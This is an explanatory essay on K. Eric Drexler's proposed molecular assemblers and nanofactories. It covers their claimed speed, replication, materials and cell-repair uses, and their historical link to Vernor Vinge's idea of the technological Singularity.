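# Drexler's molecular nanotechnology breakthrough and its place in the idea of the Singularity

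## Two ideas from the 1980s: building with molecules and the Singularity

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of manufacturing in which molecule-sized machines would build products by putting atoms in chosen places. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea in a 1981 journal paper and brought it to the public in 1986 with his popular science book *Engines of Creation*. In the early 1980s, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the name "technological Singularity" to the moment when technology produces minds greater than human ones and people can no longer foresee what comes next. The two are separate claims, one about manufacturing and the other about intelligence, though popular accounts often treat them as one idea.

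Drexler, born in 1955, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he worked on space colonies and solar sails before turning to molecular nanotechnology in the late 1970s. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to promote the technology and prepare for its dangers. Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote novels. The Singularity was partly a professional problem for him, because he could not see how to write a believable story set a century ahead if beings cleverer than him would be running the world by then.

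### Atoms, molecules and the machinery of the cell

A molecule is a group of atoms joined by chemical bonds. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2007), the updated edition of his book, Drexler suggests picturing an atom as a small marble, which makes a fairly complex molecule the size of a fist. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. A gold atom is about a third of a nanometre across, according to the US National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Just How Small Is “Nano”?*, so a nanometre is about three marbles in a row. On this scale, a sheet of paper, which is really some 100,000 nanometres thick, would be about three kilometres thick.

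Ordinary manufacturing handles atoms only in very large numbers. Drexler calls it "bulk technology" and includes both the flint axe and the silicon chip. Toolmakers chip, heat, press or spray material with little control over where individual atoms end up. Each transistor on a chip of the mid-1980s still contained trillions of atoms.

Living cells work differently. A cell copies the sequence of a gene from DNA into a strand of RNA, a related molecule. A large molecular machine, the ribosome, then reads the strand and joins amino acids, the building blocks of protein, in the order it specifies. The finished chain folds into a protein with a definite shape and function. Drexler compares the process to 1950s machine tools that cut metal under the control of punched paper tape. Some of the resulting proteins are literally machines. Those in muscle grip a protein filament, pull it, then let go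 and grip it again further along. Many bacteria swim with a reversible rotary motor that turns a corkscrew-shaped propeller. *Rise of the Molecular Machines* (Kay and Leigh, 2015) describes such motors and machines as central to almost every biological process.

Two other facts about cells supported Drexler's argument. Molecular biologists had separated the ribosome into more than fifty protein and RNA molecules, mixed these in a test tube and got working ribosomes back, so the machinery needs no ingredient that only life can supply. Cellular machinery is also accurate, even though heat constantly jostles all its parts. In some cells, the apparatus that copies DNA makes fewer than one error in 100 billion operations because enzymes check and correct the copy.

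Cells therefore prove that machines of molecular size can exist, follow a program and build other molecules. But whether people can build the stiffer, more versatile machines Drexler had in mind, which would work outside water and with materials that life never uses, remains an open question. Drexler himself conceded that no cell makes diamond fibre.

### A narrow technology and a broad field

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler used "nanotechnology" and "molecular technology" as synonyms. The central idea was the assembler, a proposed machine that would hold reactive molecules in position under programmed control and bond them to a growing object. According to the Foresight Institute's own history, Drexler had named the subject "molecular nanotechnology" by 1992, when he published the technical book *Nanosystems*.

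The longer name, "molecular nanotechnology", is useful because "nanotechnology" now covers much more. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *About Nanotechnology* defines the field as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials can behave differently than they do in bulk. For instance, they may be stronger, conduct heat better or react more readily. The definition doesn't require a machine that places atoms, so a laboratory that makes very fine silver particles is doing nanotechnology in this broad sense even if it has no interest in assemblers.

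Much of the broad field is also older than Drexler's book. The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974, and Schulz (2013), in *Nanotechnology*, traces the field's subject matter back further, to the chemistry of colloids, which are fine particles dispersed in another material. Wolfgang Ostwald was promoting colloids to the public in 1914 as a science with uses almost everywhere. In 1958 doctors reported treating patients with particles of radioactive gold in a silver coating, which carried the gold to the diseased region. Schulz even finds something close to a definition of Drexler's programme in a 1956 article by Arthur von Hippel of MIT, who wanted engineers to build materials from atoms and molecules for particular purposes.

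The meaning of "molecular nanotechnology" has also shifted. The chemistry paper *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020) calls it a rapidly developing field, referring to the synthetic hinges, rotors and switches that chemists already make out of single molecules. Drexler's proposal, which became linked to the Singularity, was for general-purpose manufacturing.

### Two senses of "Singularity"

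The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines the Singularity broadly as the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society. The same entry adds a narrower sense, introduced with "especially", of the point at which artificial intelligence outpaces human intelligence.

Vinge held to the narrow sense, in which superhuman intelligence is what matters, though he did not insist on computers as the only route to it. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) allows that it might also come from large networks together with their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the human brain. In a remark that Elon University reproduces, he called his vision "very narrow" compared with the other apocalypses in circulation.

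The wide sense was in print by 1989. In a Marc Stiegler story from that year, which the dictionary quotes, a character explains that the Singularity will come when technology changes so fast that the effort of keeping up overwhelms people. The explanation does not involve superior minds. Other fiction is harder to classify. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, which Vinge cited, biological technology rather than computing sets off a very rapid change from human to posthuman life, according to the SF Encyclopedia.

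The arrival of assemblers would itself be a Singularity if the term covers any radical technological break, provided that they did what Drexler expected. If the term requires superhuman intelligence, assemblers matter to the extent that they help produce such an intelligence or that it would use them.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through an obituary that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for other mathematicians. His friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer, had died in February 1957. In a single sentence of *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them.

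Later writers, including Vinge, usually treat this as von Neumann's own phrase, but Ulam gives no date for the conversation, uses no quotation marks and does not say which of the two men chose the word. Mathematicians routinely used the word for a point where a function breaks down, as 1/*x* does at zero. A wilder kind, the "essential" singularity, occurs in functions of complex numbers, and the function takes every possible value, with at most one exception, arbitrarily close to it. Ulam may have meant something this exact or only a mathematician's figure of speech. Either way, his sentence contains nothing about thinking machines. It follows a remark of von Neumann's that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, and Vinge took it to concern "normal progress", not superhuman intellect.

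The other early text, Feynman (1960), *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, is the transcript of a talk on miniaturization that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959. It starts by calculating that if the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* were shrunk 25,000 times in each direction, all 24 volumes would fit on the head of a pin, and every printed dot would still be 32 atoms wide. If the text were stored as code, at about 100 atoms per bit, all the books in the world would fit into a speck of dust just visible to the eye.

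Feynman then went from storing information to making machines. He again took inspiration from the cell, which stores its instructions in DNA and also moves about and manufactures substances. He imagined a set of remote-controlled mechanical hands that would build ten sets at a quarter of the size, each of which would build ten more at a quarter of that, and so on. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would together need less than two per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe. He admitted difficulties, such as very small parts sticking together through molecular attraction. Finally, he asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one, and he knew of no physical principle that ruled out "maneuvering things atom by atom".

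Feynman briefly linked very small construction to cleverer machines in 1959, a generation before *Engines of Creation*. He wanted small parts partly for use in computers. He thought a machine with millions of times as many elements could make judgments and choose its own methods of calculation, and might recognise a face, which no computer of the time could do at human speed.

Feynman's talk had little immediate effect. Schulz describes it as dormant for more than twenty years, until Drexler and others turned it into prophecy. Schulz also reports the anthropologist Chris Toumey's finding that the talk did not directly influence how nanotechnology developed.

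In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines and so start an "intelligence explosion". Feynman's talk had included no such argument about intelligence. The two texts belong to different lines of thought, and for some time few people had reason to read them together.

Drexler came across Feynman's talk in 1979, and his paper *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) begins with it. Feynman had proposed working down from large machines to small ones, whereas Drexler proposed starting with proteins, which are already exact to the atom, and designing new ones as parts for the first artificial molecular machines. A table in the paper matches the components of ordinary machinery with things found in nature: collagen serves as cables, the bacterial motor turns shafts, and enzyme systems and ribosomes act as production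 lines. Drexler also discussed applications in computing, and estimated that molecular computers could hold at least 10<sup>15</sup> active elements per cubic centimetre.

Vinge later said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the resulting change to the centre of a black hole, into which nobody can see.

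*Engines of Creation* followed in the spring of 1986. Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, published the same year, follows a few people in a far future after the rest of humanity has vanished, possibly through a Singularity. In March 1993, Vinge presented the essay that spread the idea most widely at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted human-level artificial intelligence in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

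Vinge had published the word "Singularity" and the central claim three years before *Engines of Creation* appeared, so he cannot have got them from the book. Yet by 1993 he was crediting Drexler by name with "spectacular insights about how far technical improvement may go". What did Drexler contribute to the idea of the Singularity, and does the idea depend on his work?

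## How an assembler would work and why Drexler called it a breakthrough

Drexler's case for sudden change begins with chemistry. He first had to show that engineers could get from the protein machines of the cell to a general-purpose machine for placing atoms, an argument that dates from his 1981 paper. He then had to show that such a machine would multiply and spread through industry very fast, which he argued in *Engines of Creation*.

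### Protein as the first tool

Bacteria will make almost any protein if an engineer supplies the gene. In 1981 the difficulty was knowing which protein to make, because a protein's function depends on how its chain folds, and chemists could not predict the fold of a natural chain from its amino acid sequence. Drexler argued that an engineer did not have to. Natural selection keeps any protein that folds reliably, whether or not a chemist could predict the fold, and random mutations reduce surplus stability until the chain folds only just well enough. A designer can instead choose sequences because they fold firmly and predictably. With twenty kinds of amino acid, a chain of 1,000 has some 10<sup>1300</sup> possible sequences. Even if only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, that would leave 10<sup>600</sup> to choose from.

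That calculation makes it likely that good designs exist but gives no method for finding one. The paper relied instead on better computer simulation, some knowledge of how charged and water-repelling groups behave, and trial and error. The distinction between designing and predicting soon proved sound. In a short 1988 note, Drexler cited alpha-4, a small protein that the chemist William DeGrado and his colleagues had designed from scratch while predicting how natural proteins fold was still an unsolved problem. Its stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size.

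Designed proteins would then serve as parts for machines. Heat makes such parts vibrate, but usually by only a modest fraction of the distance between atoms, so a protein arm should be able to hold a tool over one chosen atom. But protein is a poor engineering material because it needs water and moderate temperatures. In *Engines of Construction*, the first chapter of his 1986 book, Drexler points out that people use hands of flesh to make tools of steel. Protein machines would likewise build a second generation of machines from stiff solids such as ceramic or diamond.

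Drexler wrote in 1981 that a sceptic would have to hold that protein design will stay out of reach indefinitely, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. Cells are full of complex protein machines, and alpha-4 was a start on design. But Drexler had no living example of the step from protein to diamond, so he inferred it from organic chemistry. Chemists already make cages and strained rings from freely tumbling molecules, and he reasoned that a machine that holds the molecules should manage at least as much. Later objections from chemistry and physics focus on this step.

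### The arm, the tools and the tape

Holding the molecules matters because the larger a molecule is, the harder it is to change at just one site. If a chemist wants to replace one of a hundred hydrogen atoms on the surface of a large, lumpy molecule, a reagent stirred into the liquid will seldom react only at that site. This is why the largest molecules that chemists of the 1980s could build to a complicated plan were chains, which grow only at the end. A machine could instead grip the large molecule and press a small reactive one against the chosen spot. This kind of chemistry, in which position determines which bonds form, is called mechanosynthesis.

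An assembler would perform mechanosynthesis under program control. In chapter 4 of the book, Drexler describes it as a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. The whole device contains about a million atoms and up to ten thousand moving parts. Mechanisms inside the device move the arm and change the molecular tool at its tip. Behind the box, a reader runs along a tape, a long molecule whose pattern of bumps triggers the arm movements and tool changes. Conveyors bring in fuel for the motors and small groups of atoms for the product. In a later account, quoted in Freitas and Merkle's survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Drexler likens each tool to a stapler with a single staple. The arm presses the tool against the workpiece, a reaction transfers a few atoms, and the spent tool travels back down the middle of the arm while a new one comes up.

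Drexler expected assemblers to build almost anything that engineers could design, including more assemblers. But he writes in *Engines of Creation* that they will not be able to build everything that could exist, because some arrangements of atoms fall apart before anyone can complete them. Freitas and Merkle point out that the phrase "universal assembler" appears in the book only in a section heading.

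### Why a small arm is a fast one

Drexler estimated that an assembler would perform about a million operations a second. He reasoned that its arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could therefore move back and forth about fifty million times as often.

The reason is that mass shrinks faster than force. If an arm of length *L* is made smaller while its shape, material and stress stay the same, the force it can exert falls with its cross-section, as *L*², while its mass falls as *L*³. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it rises as 1/*L*. The distance the tip has to cover shrinks in proportion to *L*. The time for a stroke varies as the square root of distance divided by acceleration, which is the square root of *L*², or *L*. An arm a thousand times shorter therefore completes a stroke in a thousandth of the time, with its tip moving at the same speed. Insects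 roughly fit the rule, beating wings a thousand times shorter than a human arm about a thousand times as often. The second chapter of *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, covers scaling laws like this one and the corrections they need.

By this reckoning, an assembler arm making a million strokes a second would be moving slowly, like a person moving an arm about once a minute. Its tip would travel only a few centimetres a second.

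The rule covers only motion. For the speed of the chemistry, Drexler cited fast enzymes such as carbonic anhydrase, which process almost a million molecules a second. But an enzyme repeats one reaction, while an assembler would follow a program. The ribosome also follows a program, and it adds only about twenty amino acids a second in a fast-growing bacterium. It spends some of that time waiting for the right amino acid to drift into place. Conveyors could remove that delay, so an assembler could work faster than a ribosome. Still, Drexler's figure requires an assembler to be as fast as the best enzymes and more versatile than any enzyme.

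The arm design was larger in the second book. Freitas and Merkle describe the 1992 version as 100 nanometres long, with about four million atoms in 49 parts, not counting its base and controls. That makes it only about seven million times shorter than a human arm. At that scale, a million strokes a second would be like a person moving an arm once every seven seconds, still much slower than a person can move.

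### A copy every thousand seconds

Since 1951, when von Neumann outlined how a machine could reproduce itself, scientists had generally accepted that self-copying machines were possible. Drexler saw early signs of them in ordinary industry. A Fujitsu Fanuc plant in Japan made 250 machines a month, 100 of them robots, with nobody on the machining floor at night. But a factory that copies itself has to make every kind of part it contains, including its computer chips. A molecular replicator has a great advantage because its smallest parts are atoms, which are identical and come ready-made.

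Drexler estimated the size of such a replicator by adding up its components. Each arm would take about a million atoms, tape readers and chemical processors perhaps as many again, and a simple mechanical computer roughly 100 million. The total came to less than 150 million, but he assumed a billion to be safe and supposed that a single arm did all the work. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. With his original estimate, copying would take two and a half minutes.

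A single replicator that took 1,000 seconds to make each copy would produce 36 in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, the number would double every 1,000 seconds and reach 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion, in the same time.

The weights that Drexler gives next are easy to check. If all billion atoms were carbon, one replicator would weigh about 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> kilograms. The 69 billion replicators at the ten-hour mark would therefore weigh 1.4 milligrams, less than a typical mosquito. The rest follows from continued doubling:

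| Total mass | Doublings | Time from the first replicator | Drexler's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 milligrams | 36 | 10 hours | 10 hours (for 68 billion copies) |
| One tonne | 65.4 | 18.2 hours | less than a day |
| The Earth | 137.8 | 38.3 hours | less than two days |
| The Sun and all the planets | 156.1 | 43.4 hours | four hours after the Earth |

Drexler's figures are correct except for a small error in the last one. The Sun and planets together have about 333,000 times the mass of the Earth, and growing by that factor takes 18.4 doublings, or just over five hours.

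Drexler used the planetary figures to illustrate doubling, and added that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before then. A bottle with a kilogram of usable feedstock would be empty after about fifteen and a half hours. The replicators would also need fuel, and both the fuel and the feedstock would have to be substances they could use. In a 1990 afterword to *Engines of Creation*, Drexler compared a simple replicator to a car, which cannot refuel from tree sap by accident, and said that deliberate abuse worried him more than runaway copying.

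Waste heat would also limit how fast assemblers could build large objects. Drexler imagined a flat sheet covered with arms, each adding 10,000 atoms per layer to its own patch. If each arm placed a million atoms a second, the sheet would complete a hundred layers a second. At that rate, the layers would take about an hour to reach the thickness of paper and more than a year to reach a metre. Faster arms might build a metre in a day, but the heat from each square metre could then cook hundreds of steaks at once and might ruin the machinery.

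The steaks allow a rough estimate of the heat he had in mind. If each atom gave off one electronvolt on being placed, a modest amount compared with the three or four electronvolts in a carbon–carbon bond, a square metre of diamond growing by a metre a day would release about 330 kilowatts. With the same heat per atom, a tonne of replicators copying itself in 1,000 seconds would release about eight megawatts, and the resulting two tonnes would then release sixteen. Replicators spread thinly through a cooled vat could go on doubling for a while, but a dense mass would have to slow down or overheat.

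Drexler's remedy was to spread out the work. Small machines would make bricks and larger machines would stack them, so that most of the heat was released far from the growing object. Alternatively, assemblers could work throughout the object's volume. His example is a rocket engine grown in a steel vat. A "seed" containing the plans sits on a base plate in a milky fluid full of assemblers. The assemblers attach to the seed and to one another, and each receives its position in the plan. After a few hours, they form a scaffold in the shape of the engine. Pumps then replace the milky fluid with dissolved fuel and raw materials. Some of the assemblers let go and wash away, leaving channels for the fluid to bring in supplies and carry off heat. The rest build the engine around themselves, then withdraw and seal the gaps behind them. The process takes less than a day and requires almost no human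 attention.

### Designs that wait for their tools

Fast copying alone would only produce many assemblers. People would still need designs for things to make with them, and new machines usually take years to build, test and correct. Drexler thought design-ahead could let people finish much of this work before the first assembler ran.

The physical laws that govern ordinary matter are well known, so engineers can model a molecular machine on a computer before anyone can build it. Where the model is inexact, they can leave wide margins and prepare alternatives. Drexler compares them to Leonardo da Vinci, who drew machines that the workshops of his day could not make. He thinks modern designers have an advantage over Leonardo because they understand matter far better and can study working molecular machines in the cell.

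Once a well-funded program brings assemblers within sight, competition will push companies and governments to plan how to use them before the hardware exists, since those that wait will risk falling behind. These early designs would include better assemblers for the first crude ones to build. Once the first assemblers arrive, years of quiet work could "erupt into hardware with unprecedented suddenness". Design by artificial intelligence would shorten the process further, but design-ahead needs only engineers with good software.

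The most doubtful part is Drexler's claim that many of these designs would work when first built, since complicated machines rarely do. A simulation can reveal only the faults that its physics covers, and making parts stronger than necessary does little to protect against an unforeseen chemical reaction. But assemblers would also speed up debugging, because engineers who can make a prototype in an hour can test several versions in a day. Design-ahead could therefore lead to very rapid change even if it didn't produce finished products immediately.

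How sudden the change would be also depends on when the work starts. In his 1990 afterword, Drexler argued for beginning serious development early, because the less advanced technology available then would slow progress and leave more time for public debate. By the same reasoning, a long delay would make the change more abrupt, because computers and design tools would keep improving in the meantime and people would be better prepared to exploit the first assembler when it arrived.

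### What Drexler meant by "the breakthrough"

Drexler uses the word "breakthrough" in more than one sense in *Engines of Creation*. In the first chapter, it means the whole transformation he expects. He promises "the greatest technological breakthrough in history" and ends the chapter by comparing the coming changes to the industrial revolution, antibiotics and nuclear weapons combined in "one massive breakthrough". In the third chapter, "the assembler breakthrough" is a specific engineering event, the arrival of working assemblers, which comes before the transformation and leads to it. Drexler gave no date for this event, but he predicted that the developments he described would sweep the world within ten to fifty years, which from 1986 means between 1996 and 2036.

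Near the end of the book, Drexler writes of "the assembler and AI breakthroughs". He warns that they may arrive with "unprecedented abruptness", but expects their approach to become steadily more obvious, giving the public at least some warning. In the closing paragraph, he tells readers who live through the change that their great-grandchildren may pester them about childhood "back before the Breakthrough", what growing old was like, and what they thought when they heard it was coming.

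Drexler does not define the capitalised word "Breakthrough", but he seems to mean the whole transition, as a divide between two periods of history. The preceding pages discuss assemblers, artificial intelligence and cell repair machines together, and the question about growing old makes sense only if medicine has changed as much as manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's *Bottom Up Technology*, a chapter of the follow-up book *Unbounding the Future*, uses the word in the same way when it describes a theme park that recreates life "in the early Breakthrough years". COMPUTE! (1987), a home-computer magazine, read it more narrowly, identifying the breakthrough simply as nanotechnology when it printed the great-grandchildren passage.

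### From loose replicators to factories

Drexler soon stopped picturing tiny replicators as the main machines of industry. *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), his MIT doctoral thesis under the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky, dealt with the engineering of molecular machines. *Nanosystems* followed a year later, and its main design is a factory small enough to fit on a desktop, which Drexler and others later called a nanofactory.

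In Freitas and Merkle's summary, small organic molecules enter the factory in solution, and sorting mechanisms pick out and orient the right ones. Mills then bring the molecules together on moving belts, repeating the same few reactions to make blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Programmable arms join the blocks into larger pieces, which go to larger and slower arms, through ten stages in all. Drexler illustrated this scheme, known as convergent assembly, with a car. If robots build the car from a thousand pieces, and smaller robots build each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on, ten levels are enough to reach single molecules. The factory would weigh about a kilogram and make a one-kilogram object about 20 centimetres across in roughly an hour.

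No single machine in this factory can copy itself, so none has to carry a complete set of equipment. Instructions can also come from outside. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a proposal in *Nanosystems* to replace onboard computers and stored instructions with broadcast instructions. In the 1986 estimate, the onboard computer accounted for about 100 million of the replicator's 150 million atoms.

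In a 2006 letter printed at the front of the anniversary edition, Drexler called his earlier approach "needlessly complex and inefficient" and said there was no need to build tiny self-replicating machines. He expected a 10-kilogram factory to produce 10 kilograms of goods in hours or less, such as a stack of laptops with a billion processors each, and he expected raw materials to be the main cost.

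The speed argument still holds after this revision, since it depends on the size of the moving parts and not on whether they float free. Drexler repeated it in a 2003 debate with the chemist Richard Smalley. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records that he said parts a million times smaller work a million times as often and make a factory that much more productive for its weight. Design-ahead still applies too, because engineers can prepare designs before a nanofactory exists, just as they could for an assembler.

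Exponential growth also remains, in a more controlled form. Freitas and Merkle note that if the factory can make all its own components, it can produce a second factory in about an hour. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, by Phoenix, likewise concludes that his design should be able to duplicate itself. The Foresight Institute predicts that the time needed to double the stock of capital would fall to days or less. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, recommended manufacturing without self-replicating machines, but the paper he was defending, which he wrote with Phoenix, is titled "Safe Exponential Manufacturing".

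If nothing slowed it, one kilogram of factory that doubled every hour would become a tonne in ten hours and a million tonnes in thirty. But people would have to supply each factory with feedstock, power and cooling, and decide that they wanted another. At one electronvolt per atom, a million tonnes of factories, each making its own weight in an hour, would release more than two terawatts of heat, over half the average rate at which the world generates electricity. Nanofactories could therefore spread much faster than any existing industry, but they would not reach a million tonnes in thirty hours.

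The revision weakens the link between the first working assembler and the sudden change that follows. In the 1986 account, one replicator in a bottle was nearly enough, because within a day it could become tonnes of productive machinery. In the later scheme, engineers must first build a nanofactory. A one-kilogram nanofactory contains some 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms, and a single arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to build it. The builders would need enormous numbers of arms, and the obvious way to get them is to have small machines make more small machines. *Nanosystems* therefore includes a minimal assembler, which Freitas and Merkle describe as having about a hundred moving parts and 20 million atoms. This self-copying machinery helps engineers reach the first factory but is no longer the means of production afterwards. The sudden change would start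 when that factory was complete, perhaps years after the first assembler arm moved an atom.

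## What the breakthrough would change in materials, bodies and brains

Marvin Minsky set out the consequences of molecular manufacturing in his foreword to Drexler's 1986 book. He argued that what people can do depends on what they can build. Machines that stack atoms could make stronger and lighter materials, and so better spacecraft. They could also make devices that travel along capillaries and repair living cells, which would let doctors heal disease and reverse ageing. Eventually people could assemble vast numbers of tiny parts into intelligent machines, perhaps with trillions of processors working in parallel.

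Minsky thought nanotechnology could change material life more than electricity had, or than the replacement of sticks and stones by metals and cement. He could compare the effect of artificial intelligence on how people think only to the effects of language and writing. He also warned that a long forecast is like a tall, slender tower, in which each conclusion needs several supports before another is added. He believed Drexler had supplied those supports. The argument does start from well-established physics, but it has less support as it moves from materials to bodies and brains.

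### Stronger materials

Coal and diamond are both mostly carbon, but they differ because their atoms are arranged differently. In an ordinary piece of metal, the atoms form many small crystals with gaps and misplaced rows, and the metal bends when rows slip past one another. Glass breaks when a crack spreads from a tiny flaw, because the load concentrates at the tip of the crack and snaps one bond after another. Both materials fail at a small fraction of the load their bonds could carry if they shared it evenly. A machine that placed every atom could leave out the flaws. Carbon is the obvious material for such a machine to build with because its atoms are light and each can form four strong bonds, which together make a rigid framework.

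Drexler estimated that a diamond fibre would be over fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium. This engineering estimate is cautious. In theory, flawless diamond can withstand a pull of about 90 gigapascals even in its weakest direction, while a good aircraft aluminium fails at a little over half a gigapascal. Diamond is about a quarter denser, so by these figures it is more than a hundred times as strong for the same weight.

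Diamond is strong but brittle, and it shatters under a hammer. Drexler proposed building with bundles of interlocked fibres, so that the structure yields before it breaks and cracks don't spread. He imagined a rocket engine grown in a vat, with diamond fibre where it needs strength and sapphire where it gets hot. He expected it to weigh over 90 per cent less than a metal engine. That estimate is less certain than the figure for the fibre, because heat, vibration and joints also affect how heavy an engine has to be.

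Strong fibres would also leave room for machinery inside the material. In the sixth chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler describes a spacesuit that moves with its wearer and can multiply the force of each movement by ten. He calculated that diamond fibre would need to fill only about one per cent of the fabric's cross-section to make it as strong as steel. Much of the rest could hold electric motors 50 nanometres across, along with computers and cooling channels. He checked the forces, the power supply and the waste heat, but left one problem in coordinating the motors "as an exercise for future control-system designers".

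### What things would cost

Drexler expected the new products to be cheap as well as strong. In *Engines of Creation*, he argues that labour costs would disappear because machines would build the machines. Capital would cost almost nothing because productive equipment could double many times a day. Most products would consist of elements abundant in dirt and air, such as carbon, oxygen and silicon, and solar collectors built by assemblers would supply the energy. Taxes would shrink too, since most of them are a percentage of the price. The cost of a product would therefore fall towards the cost of its raw materials and its design.

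In his 2006 letter, Drexler estimated that with feedstock at a dollar per kilogram, a typical industrial price, a nanofactory could make a flexible sheet that turns sunlight into electricity for about one cent per square metre, and one of his billion-processor laptops for about ten cents, before shipping.

Both prices are based on the weight of the feedstock. One cent buys ten grams, so the sheet must weigh ten grams per square metre, which makes it less than a tenth as thick as paper. Ten cents buys the 100 grams needed for the computer. A ten-kilogram batch would yield a hundred computers or a thousand square metres of sheet.

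Energy would add about 22 cents per kilogram to the cost of a carbon product. This assumes the earlier rate of one electronvolt per atom, or about 2.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. On these assumptions, Drexler's claim that raw materials would be the main cost holds, though the cost of electricity would not be negligible.

The figures leave out the cost of design. In 1986 Drexler expected automated engineering systems to remove nearly all of that cost, but in the 2006 letter he said that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence still required new ideas. Without such systems, hardware would become more like software, which costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy. Millions of buyers could share the design cost of a popular laptop, but the buyer of a one-off machine would have to pay all of it. The owner of a patent, or of the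 only nanofactory, could also charge far more than a dime.

The estimate of low production cost thus depends on a working nanofactory. The wider claim, that most people would enjoy what now counts as vast wealth, is an assertion about markets and governments. Drexler conceded part of this when he wrote that everything will still cost something, because people will always value matter, energy, information and human service.

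Drexler's proposal for global warming depends on cheap solar sheet. He calculated that taking 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere and compressing it for storage would require several terawatts of power for ten years. Solar arrays covering a square 200 kilometres on a side could supply it. An area that size in a sunny desert receives about ten terawatts of sunlight on average, so the sheet would have to convert a third or more of the light. At a cent per square metre, the sheet would cost $400 million, not including supports, wiring, land and the machinery that captures the gas.

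### Lighter spacecraft

Light, strong materials matter more to a rocket than to almost any other machine. To reach orbit, a single-stage rocket that burns hydrogen and oxygen must be about 88 per cent propellant by weight at take-off. The other 12 per cent has to cover engines, tanks, wings and cargo. If the hardware takes up ten per cent, two per cent is left for cargo. Hardware of the same strength at a tenth of the weight would raise the cargo to 11 per cent, more than five times as much. This is why Drexler pictured a craft that flies easily from a runway into space and back.

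Drexler also described much larger projects, in which replicators powered by sunlight would turn asteroids into more replicators and settlements with a million times the Earth's land area. He calculated that ten minutes of the sunlight falling on the Earth carries enough energy to put everyone alive into orbit, if a tenth of it could be converted into motion. The calculation is correct for the five billion people of the mid-1980s, but it counts only the mass of their bodies, without vehicles, air or luggage.

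Calculations like these show that energy and materials would not prevent people from settling space. They don't show how soon that would happen or how many people would want to go. Drexler expected molecular technology to "swiftly and dramatically" surpass everything achieved in space by older means. His expectation relied on automated engineers, which he thought could design the suit in a morning and have it built by the afternoon.

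### Machines that repair cells

In medicine, Drexler thought existing tools were either too coarse or too simple. A surgeon can see a problem and plan a repair, but even the finest scalpel is huge compared with a cell and kills thousands of cells as it cuts. A drug acts on single molecules but drifts about until it happens to hit its target. He proposed machines about the size of bacteria and viruses that would enter cells, inspect them and repair their molecules.

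For each task, Drexler pointed to something in nature that already does it. White blood cells move through tissue, and viruses enter cells. Antibodies recognise molecules by their shape, and digestive enzymes take molecules apart. A growing cell builds every kind of molecule it contains. Separated molecules can rejoin, as the parts of the ribosome do. These examples make a strong case that each step is physically possible, but no natural machine performs them all on a cell with unfamiliar damage.

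Repairing a cell requires a computer, as Drexler (1985) explained in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk to a life-extension meeting at Lake Tahoe. A dividing cell follows a fixed program in a fairly simple situation, but a repair machine would have to recognise a complicated pattern of molecules and decide what to do about it.

Drexler estimated the computer's size from a mechanical design in which sliding rods carry the signals. The rods are chains of carbon atoms about 0.3 nanometres wide, roughly ten thousand times thinner than the wires on chips that were then a few years old. Shrinking a device by that factor in all three dimensions reduces its volume a trillionfold. The processor of an Apple Macintosh would then fit into less than a thousandth of a cubic micrometre, and a typical human cell has room for about a million such processors.

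The repair system would use only a small part of that space. Drexler sets aside two cubic micrometres, or a five-hundredth of the cell, for a central computer and database that could identify the hundred thousand or so human proteins and record the position of every large molecule in the cell. Perhaps thousands of smaller devices, each with a simple computer, would do the physical work. If atoms were the size of marbles, one of these devices would be as big as a three-storey house, and the cell would be a kilometre across.

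To repair a protein, a device would move along the chain and identify each amino acid by touch. It would send the sequence to the central computer, which would look for the closest match among normal proteins and return the correct structure. The device would then replace any wrong amino acid and cut any cross-link, a stray bond that ties the protein to another molecule. Identifying molecules would also reveal the larger structures they belong to. A fibre containing the protein tubulin, for example, must be a microtubule, one of the cell's internal struts.

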